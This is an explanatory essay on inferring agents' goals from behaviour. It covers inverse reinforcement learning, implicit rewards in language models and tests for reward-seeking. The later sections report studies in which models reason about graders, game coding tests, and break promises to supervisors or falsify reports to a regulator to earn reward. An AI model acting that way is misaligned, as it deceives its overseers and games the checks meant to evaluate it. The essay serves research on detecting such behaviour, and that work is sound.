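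An agent can also look noisy because it sees something the tester has not recorded, which is how Rawat and Rust explain the private shocks in economists' models. Suppose someone swaps the wires in 28.9 per cent of episodes, and a light tells the agent when this has happened. An agent that always goes to L will press a with probability 0.711. If the tester overlooks the light and assumes that the agent is soft-optimal with a reward that depends only on the state, they will calculate that L is worth 1 more than R, though the agent's real preference could be a thousand times stronger.

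### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor or nearly correct dynamics does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would give one. On their scale from 0 to 1 for how differently two rewards rank policies, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however small the error. Almost any two rewards are about 0.5 apart, so the guarantee is hardly better than it would be for a guessed reward.

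The two-button environment shows how this can happen. Suppose the soft-optimal agent has a discount factor of 0.9, but the tester believes it is 0.89. One reward that fits her data gives 89.9 for pressing a, −100 for leaving L and 0 for everything else, since

89.9 − 0.89 × 100 = 0.9

With the correct discount factor, the same reward makes pressing a worth 89.9 − 90 = −0.1. An agent with this reward would prefer b, so the inferred reward does not reproduce the behaviour that the tester inferred it from. The problem has the same source as the failures of transfer described earlier, but here it is triggered by a small error in the tester's assumed discount factor rather than by a change in the world.

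An error in the dynamics has a similar effect through successor redistribution. If she thinks a move in the flat succeeds with probability 0.74, when the true probability is 0.75, then a reward of −100 for getting from the hall to the kitchen and about +285 for catching on the rug will seem to her to cancel out on average. At the true probability, they average to a net penalty, which would keep the robot out of the kitchen.

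Both examples need enormous rewards that almost cancel. If the tester knows that every reward in the two-button environment lies between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can shift the predicted log-odds by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate note that such a restriction is useful only if the true reward is among those allowed. In an extreme case, where the reward is known to fall on a single transition, a wrong discount factor does not change which policy is optimal.

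They also prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward is robust to small errors in the observed policy. An agent that presses a with probability 0.501 and one that presses it with probability 0.499 have opposite preferences, and a modest sample will not distinguish them. Ruling out small rewards does not help, because potential shaping can add large numbers to a reward while leaving the agent nearly indifferent. The problem is less serious for an agent in a known environment, since a nearly indifferent agent loses almost nothing when someone gets its preference backwards.

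The theorems describe worst cases, so they leave open how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. A tester should therefore repeat her inference with slightly different discount factors, dynamics and kinds of noise, and distrust any conclusion that changes.

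### Unknown beliefs

An agent's behavior depends on both its beliefs and its rewards, so different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. A soft-optimal agent that is sure of the wiring and values L at 1 has log-odds of 0.9 for pressing a. So does an agent that values L at 2 but thinks each button has a one-in-four chance of leading to the wrong room. A reward can also include a belief. The candidate "likes pressing a" might be a rough description of an agent that wants L and believes that a leads there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether handwritten or learned, often mix ends with means in this way.

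Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how much an observer can predict if the agent's beliefs are the only thing she does not know. She knows the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximize, which is scaled from 0 to 1. The agent always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own causal model of the world. It is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the results of each decision in the training environment are exactly right. Even so, several causal models can give identical predictions in training but different predictions about what would happen after an intervention.

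In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and gets a utility of 1 if the patient does well. Blood pressure has two possible levels, and 40 per cent of patients are at level 1. The table gives the percentage of patients with each combination of blood pressure and outcome.

| | Level 1, good outcome | Level 1, bad outcome | Level 0, good outcome | Level 0, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
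| Treatment 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. It changes nothing for the 40 per cent who would have been at level 1 anyway, but nobody saw the other 60 per cent at level 1 in training. Treatment 1 worked for everyone who was at that level, but those patients may already have been fitter, and fitness could affect both blood pressure and recovery. The agent's model could therefore contain any belief about how the 60 per cent will respond.

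Treatment 1 succeeds for at least 40 per cent of all patients and at most 100 per cent. Treatment 0 succeeds for at least 20 per cent and at most 80 per cent. The *preference gap* is how much better the agent expects one treatment to be than the other. The most that the observer can guarantee is:

treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

Neither number is positive, so she cannot rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit every figure in the table. In one, with the second drug, treatment 1 has a success rate of 80 per cent and treatment 0 has a rate of 20 per cent, so an agent with this model would choose treatment 1. In the other, with the same drug, treatment 1 has a rate of 40 per cent and treatment 0 has a rate of 80 per cent, so the agent would choose treatment 0.

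The observer can rule out a choice exactly when the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that choice. If the agent knows nothing more about the patient when it decides, this happens when

P(level 1 and good outcome | alternative) + P(level 1 and bad outcome | choice) > 1

If the treatments do not affect blood pressure, neither probability can exceed the share of patients who were at level 1 in training. The condition can then hold only if that share was above one half. If the share had been 90 per cent, with the same success rates at level 1, treatment 1 would succeed for at least 90 per cent of patients on the second drug, and treatment 0 for at most 45 + 10 = 55 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the agent would not choose treatment 0.

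A developer can also get a firm prediction by including the intervention in training. If the agent had treated patients who were taking the second drug, its beliefs about them would be right and she could calculate its choice. Bellot and colleagues prove that training in several environments gives tighter bounds, even when none of them exactly matches the new environment. She can also make a firm prediction if she and the agent both know that no hidden cause links blood pressure to recovery. The expected success rates with the second drug are then 100 and 50 per cent, so the agent will choose treatment 1.

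Weaker assumptions make the guarantees worse, as these variations on the medical example show:

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known utility, exact beliefs about training | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Known utility, beliefs about training off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a proxy that is at least 90 per cent likely to be satisfied when the true outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
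| Agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer does not know how | −1 | −1 |

The lowest possible gap is −1, so in the last case behaviour in training gives no information about the choice. The proxy row covers a developer who knows neither her agent's beliefs nor its exact goal. Its formula is 0.9 times the share of patients who were at level 1 and did well, minus 1. This is never positive, so the simple bound cannot rule out any choice, however closely the proxy follows the true outcome.

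Even an observer who knows the agent's utility cannot infer some of its beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the agent thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as the other gender. They prove that behaviour can never show that the agent believes its decision is unfair in this sense, or even that it believes the decision is nearly fair.

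The two-button environment avoids these difficulties because the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has tried both buttons and knows exactly how someone has rewired them, there are no hidden causes for it to misunderstand. Agents that deal with patients or customers rarely know this much, so a tester has to consider what the training data could have taught the agent about the change she is considering.

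### Whether a trained agent has a goal at all

All of this still assumes that the agent has a reward or utility of some kind. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training an agent on a reward is less closely connected to the agent wanting that reward than people expect. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions, using the reward to calculate changes to the network's weights. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and nothing in that process requires the agent to care about the reward itself.

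Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to the success, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would mainly train it to press buttons, and training has given it no reason to want that.

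One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes with reward, such as reaching red objects when the goal is the only red object. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced people who care about many other things.

Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. But the proofs require demanding conditions. Rawat and Rust note that *Q*-learning, for instance, has to try every action in every state infinitely often. Turner points out that any real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. A person can likewise avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never taking it, however rewarding it would be.

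Turner allows for exceptions. If an agent already thinks about reward when it succeeds, training may strengthen those thoughts, and the choice of algorithm may also matter. A system designed to calculate and maximize its future reward does pursue reward. The essay does not address training that starts from a language model.

This argument is narrower than it may sound. Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A robot that wants to be in the kitchen, whether or not the developer is still scoring it, is not a reward optimizer, but its objective may still be a function that assigns 1 to the kitchen and 0 to everywhere else. The essay *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the states an agent steers towards from the measure of success that updates it. After training ends, the agent keeps steering towards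 those states but is no longer updated.

Turner's second claim, that a reward function is best understood as a schedule of reinforcement and does not express how good different outcomes are, is more of a challenge to inverse reinforcement learning. If that is right, there is no reason to expect training on a reward to leave a reward function in the agent. Training could instead leave a collection of responses triggered by different situations. Some evidence from mazes and games fits this picture, including the mouse whose pursuit of cheese depended on its straight-line distance, and the CoinRun agent whose actor and critic disagreed about a permeable wall.

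The usual reply is that a behavioural objective only has to predict behaviour. Bellot and colleagues take this position, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bear hibernates *as if* it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps people anticipate how bears will behave as the climate warms, whatever happens in a bear's brain. Their bounds likewise apply to any system whose behaviour can be represented by a causal model and a utility function. On this view, Brown and Young's object scores succeeded because they predicted choices the researchers had not used to fit them, and nobody needed to find the scores inside the network.

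The reply is good, but it makes the behavioural objective a claim that tests could contradict. The two sides predict different behaviour when the dynamics change. If an agent pursues an outcome, it should find new means of reaching it once it knows that the old ones have stopped working. If training has only strengthened particular responses, the agent should repeat them wherever the situation looks familiar, even when they no longer achieve anything useful.

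Two tests in the two-button environment can distinguish three kinds of agent. Suppose all three always pressed a in training, where the developer rewarded them for leaving L. She freezes the weights so that rewards no longer alter the agent, and makes sure it knows about each change she makes.

| Agent | Wires swapped, reward still for L | Original wires, reward now for R |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to be in L | b | a |
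| Wants the reward signal | b | b |
| Repeats the response that training strengthened | a | a |

Turner's first claim implies that few agents trained this way will press b in the right-hand column, but it doesn't cover what they will do after the swap. Someone who expects a stable goal in the rooms should predict b after the swap, while someone who expects a learned response should predict a.

The result will depend on how varied the training was. An agent trained on hundreds of wirings could learn to trace each wire, so it would pass the swap whether or not it had anything like a goal. A habit that covers every possible environment is the third planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's scheme, and we cannot distinguish it from a goal by behaviour alone. A failure is ambiguous too, because an agent that likes the button or has not noticed the swap will also press a.

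A tester can use a goal to predict an agent's behavior without settling whether the agent really has one. She can fit a reward to the agent's choices in some environments, then use it to predict choices in others that differ more and more from training. She should compare its accuracy with that of a simpler rule, such as "the agent will do whatever it did in the most similar training situation". If the reward predicts better, it is worth keeping as a description of the agent. If she has to fit a different reward in each new environment, she should stop using one and predict from the similarity to training.

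## Applying these methods to language models

A language model is a neural network that continues text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester who has the model can compute the exact probability of any response. This makes its policy easier to observe than a robot's or a person's, but its environment is harder to specify because its behaviour can depend on the situation it infers, including whether someone is grading it.

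### The reward implied by a model's probabilities

Developers usually start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and then train it further with reinforcement learning. To stop it drifting into nonsense that happens to earn a high reward, they often charge a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the *reference model*. In the simplest case, the model receives a prompt x, writes a response y, receives a reward f(x, y), and the episode ends. For each prompt, training then maximizes the average over the model's own responses of

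f(x, y) − λ × log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference model, and λ sets the price of moving away from it. To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( f(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving this for f and substituting the result into the first expression gives

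λ log Z(x) − λ × log [ π(y | x) / π*(y | x) ]

The first term is the same for every policy. The average of log [ π / π* ] is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. If training reaches it, the reward must satisfy

f(x, y) = λ log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + λ log Z(x)

Anyone who has both models and knows λ can compute the first term, but the second could be any function of the prompt. This is the single-step case of Cao and colleagues' formula, so it leaves one free number for each prompt instead of one for each state.

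Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a refund. The reference model is equally likely to give a polite reply or a rude one, the trained model is polite 80 per cent of the time, and λ is 0.1. The reward for the polite reply must be 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, higher than the reward for the rude one. The tester can't tell whether the polite reply's reward is 1 or −1, or whether the chatbot gets more reward from refund requests than from questions about opening hours. This is harmless if the chatbot can't influence what people ask it. In a longer conversation it would matter, because a model that got more reward from refund requests could increase its reward by steering customers towards them.

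*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to training language models. In the standard model of human preferences, a person's choice between two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the unknown term, which is the same for both responses, cancels. Developers can therefore train a language model directly on people's choices, without first building a separate reward model.

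The computable part, λ log [ π / π_ref ], is called the model's *implicit reward*. Every language model has one, however it was trained, just as every policy that tries all actions is soft-optimal for some reward. If training with the penalty succeeded, the implicit reward matches the training reward, which the developer already knows. Otherwise, the implicit reward is one for which the model would be optimal, and the developer needs other evidence to show that the model pursues it.

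Implicit rewards can also be inaccurate on new text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared them with explicit rewards, which use an extra output layer to turn the network's internal representation of a response into a score. Researchers can train both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from the same model. The implicit rewards generalized worse because they relied more on the specific tokens in a response.

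Rewards that fit the same comparisons form an equivalence class with respect to those comparisons. If the evidence were the whole policy, rewards in the same class would differ only by a function of the prompt, so they would rank any two responses to the same prompt the same way. A finite set of comparisons leaves much more room for disagreement, so the form an analyst chooses for the reward helps determine how it scores every other response, much as the choice of an anchor action did for the economists.

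### Inferring a training reward from sampled text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models they had trained themselves, so they could check the inferred reward against the one used in training. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. A classifier scored each output for toxicity, and less toxic outputs received higher rewards.

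To infer that reward, they paired a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic output from the original model for the same prompt. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of the text. An algorithm adjusted the weights to score the non-toxic output higher than the toxic one, and it counted pairs ranked in the wrong order twice as heavily as pairs ranked in the right order.

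They began with a toy version of 500 short sentences, each describing something with a single adjective, half of them toxic. Adding toxic examples improved the inferred reward, while adding more non-toxic ones made it slightly worse. In the larger experiments, the inferred rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger one. (The paper's abstract gives a more cautious "up to 85%".)

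These figures are weaker evidence about the models' objectives than they appear, because the researchers had already sorted the outputs by toxicity when they formed the pairs. If the training had rewarded short replies instead, pairs sorted the same way would still have produced a reward that detected toxicity. A better check would use unsorted outputs, or repeat the procedure on a model trained for something else.

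The inferred rewards also predicted the toxicity labels slightly better than the training reward did. This is useful for building a toxicity filter, but it means the inferred rewards disagree with the training reward about some texts, so they are not the reward that trained the model.

Joselowitz and colleagues list non-identifiability among the problems their experiments revealed. Several inferred rewards can fit their data equally well, partly because rescaling the weights, or adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, leaves every pair of outputs in the same order. Also, if the toxic outputs tend to contain more exclamation marks, a reward that penalizes insults and one that penalizes exclamation marks might both sort the sample almost perfectly, yet disagree about a friendly message full of exclamation marks.

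A later method, from *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), learns mainly from pairs of texts that the current inferred reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. On detoxified language models, it did better than earlier inverse methods, and the rewards it inferred were more useful for training new models. Focusing on these pairs is sensible because candidate rewards are most likely to disagree about near-ties. But the texts still come from the same setting, so the method cannot distinguish between two rewards that agree on all of them.

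Toxicity is also an easy case because a reader can see it in the text. A reader can't see an objective such as winning a grader's approval in the same way, because a model with that objective would write non-toxic text as long as it expected graders to reward it.

### A goal that more training may not expose

Automated graders score much of what language models do in training, for example by running tests on the code they write. A model could learn to write code that works, or to work out what the grader will check and supply that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect some other goal, for instance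 by avoiding further modification.

Reward-seeking is different from *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that earned a high reward in a boat game by spinning in circles, although it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a coding model might consider cheating on a test but write honest code, as its developers wanted, only because it expects the grader to notice cheating.

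When agents in games learned the wrong goal, developers could often fix the problem by adding levels in which the intended and learned goals required different behavior. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking, and the two-button environment illustrates why. Suppose the developer trains on a hundred different wirings, and the grader gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves L. One agent wants to be in L, while another wants the grader's approval and knows what the grader rewards. Both follow the wires to L every time and receive the full 0.9, and training on a hundred more wirings would not distinguish them.

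If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, training can favour the reward-seeker. Suppose the grader rewards R instead of L in 1 per cent of episodes, and something on the screen shows when this happens. The agent that wants L averages 0.891, while the reward-seeker still gets 0.9. Training on the levels with the highest regret does not help either, because a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly has no regret.

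This is consistent with Amin and Singh's proof that, for any two goals that differ by more than their units, some environment will separate them. Their theorem assumes that the agent's reward is a fixed function of the state and that the tester can choose the dynamics freely, and these two premises are hard to satisfy together here.

If the developer's description of the state covers only the rooms, the first premise fails, because the reward-seeker values L under one grader and R under another and so has no fixed reward for the rooms. She can solve this by adding the grader's approval to the state, but then the second premise fails during training. She would need episodes in which the intended action does not win approval, and since approval is the training reward, those episodes would train the agent to do the wrong thing.

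With the weights frozen, she can still run the earlier test of moving the reward to R. But the agent has to be told about the move, and a language model may infer more from being told than that the reward has moved.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers can tell a language model what a grader prefers by stating it in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues found that models can recognize this as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. Such a model looks loyal to users but may be seeking the approval of whoever set the test.

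A second difficulty is that testers often need implausible preferences, such as a rule from OpenAI's leadership about how to write loops. A model that read such a rule in a prompt would probably not believe it was real.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. Another language model wrote thousands of style guides, news articles, meeting transcripts and similar texts, all set in a world where the grader rewards a particular thing. The model under test then learned to predict these texts, much as it had with ordinary text in its original training. The documents describe only what the grader and others prefer, not how AI models respond, because the model might simply copy a described response.

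In early experiments, the researchers instilled one preference at a time, and the results were hard to interpret. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. It might start using them to please the grader, or because it infers that users must like them too. In one case, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law and switched to comprehensions.

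Their solution was to train two copies of the same model on opposite conflicts. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, while the other learns the reverse. Each copy trains on roughly 9,200 documents, or about 20 million tokens. The researchers then give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each one uses comprehensions. Their measure is

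gap = log-odds in the first copy − log-odds in the second copy

A simple model shows what this reveals. Suppose a language model's log-odds of using a comprehension are the sum of an ordinary habit h, a weight g for the grader's preference and a weight u for the users' preference, with a minus sign when that party prefers loops. Then

first copy: h + g − u

second copy: h − g + u

gap = 2(g − u)

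These are much like the two equations for the swapped wires, except that the two environments differ only in what the agent believes about them. Both copies have the same tasks and tools.

Subtracting also removes any change that the documents made to both copies alike. This matters because training on documents alters the weights, so neither copy is quite the agent that the tester wanted to study. Subtracting does not remove a change that favours one party. The researchers matched the two sets of documents in length, variety and tone, but they say they cannot rule out some difference that favours one party.

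The gap gives only the difference between the two weights. A model that gives both parties the same large weight would have a gap of zero, and so would one that ignores both. Højmark and colleagues compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. Adding the same amount to all four weights would leave every gap unchanged. The researchers expected the EU law to matter least and used it as a baseline, which makes it something like an anchor action.

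They first tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. For example, the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users did not than when users preferred them and the grader did not.

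On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned that way and that this version had learned its loyalty least well. Its gaps had still moved towards users compared with the original model's. This suggests trusting how the gap changes from one version of a model to another more than its sign in any one version.

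### What the belief tests found

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, or saved versions, of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They came from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. They chose features with no correct choice, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

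On average over the tasks, the three gaps involving the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. In the simple model, this would happen if g rose during training and the other weights did not change.

The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other tasks the researchers examined closely. A later checkpoint might also show larger gaps because it absorbs the documents better, or because it reasons for longer and has more chances to recall them. The flat gaps between the other parties don't rule out these explanations, since better absorption would multiply a gap near zero and leave it near zero. Højmark and colleagues checked these and several other explanations separately and found that none adequately explained the rise.

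They then tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. A model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, and it can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swap what the grader and the leadership want. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts. The log-odds gap is calculated from these rates.

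| o3 checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so they did not cause that behaviour. The large effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which led the second copy to keep its promise 91 per cent of the time. A developer who saw only that copy might conclude that the model valued honesty.

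The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after *either* set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that documents about honesty made honesty more salient to the model, whichever side the grader was on. Comparing the two copies removes this shared change. The gap was also small early in training and large later in a second task, where a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

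In one attempt, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code and that the tests would fail if it kept its word, so it should make the promise and break it. The model knew what its developers wanted but chose what it expected the grader to reward.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. They compared each with its unmodified counterpart, using comprehensions as the feature and averaging over the three pairs that involved the grader. The shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. Cheating on tests has little to do with how a programmer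 builds a list, so the increases suggest that the models had learned something broader than a few ways to cheat. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, because a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. A gap near zero is ambiguous because the two copies of some models seldom recalled the documents in certain tasks, and a copy that does not recall what the grader prefers cannot act on it, whatever its goal.

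vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, and a null result could have several causes, but it counts against the idea that such training always makes a model seek reward. Meinke, who is one of the authors of the o3 study, takes a stronger view and writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

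The method might also fail if a model noticed that someone had implanted its beliefs. The researchers skipped two steps of the usual procedure, which made the documents easier to recall but the beliefs slightly easier to detect. They searched all the models' outputs for signs of doubt and found no clear case. This is reassuring about the reasoning the models wrote down, but a model can act on a suspicion without mentioning it.

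Evidence from inside the network can help here. Højmark and colleagues cite two reports from the AI company Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so it had been using that representation to earn reward. Behaviour during training could not have shown this, because a model with the intended goal could have produced the same outputs.

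### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader. These responses succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the rest succeed 50 per cent of the time. If training reproduces responses in proportion to their success, the share that reason about the grader becomes

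(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.118

After about a dozen rounds at the same success rates, half of all responses would have the trait, although the grader never tested for it. Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average equal to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. Here that is 0.009 / 0.51, or about 0.018, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.118.

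Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for the reinforcement learning of language models. The equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in the models they trained. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues also describe mathematically the pressures that make traits more common. They argue that measuring these pressures gives researchers a common basis for testing arguments about why traits spread.

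One such argument, from the online essay *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. As a rough illustration, suppose each success adds 0.01 to the log-odds of using the same strategy again. Over training, reasoning about the grader produces 1,000 successes, and habits that each work in only one kind of environment produce 1,000 in total. With one kind of environment, the grader strategy and the single habit both gain 10. With ten kinds, the grader strategy still gains 10 in every environment, but each habit gains only 1. A model could then start out e⁹, or about 8,100, times less likely to reason about the grader than to follow the habit for a given environment, and still end up doing both equally often.

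*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a more careful toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, no matter how rare it is at the start. The argument depends on what a model learns in one environment carrying over to others. If a model that learned to predict graders in coding tasks had to learn to do so again for mathematics, reward-seeking would lose its advantage.

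Doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, so varied training would favor it just as it would favor seeking reward. Variety is therefore a reason to expect broad goals over narrow habits, but not a reason to expect any particular broad goal. Which one wins could depend on how common each was at the start of training and on how often the grader makes mistakes, since only a reward-seeking model benefits from those mistakes.

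Developers have some influence over that last factor. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting, so a model that follows instructions can earn the same reward as one that pursues the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues note that this only partly reduces the problem and can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

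Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that all lead a model to do about as well as possible in training, and says there is no special reason to expect this one over the others. For example, a model whose goal was to avoid modification would please its graders for as long as their scores affected its training. The test on o3 cannot distinguish such a model from one that seeks approval for its own sake, because both follow the grader. A tester could instead teach one copy of the model that developers use the scores to retrain it, and another copy that they throw the scores away. A model that sought approval for its own sake would follow the grader in both cases, while one that was avoiding modification would have no reason to do so once the scores had no effect.
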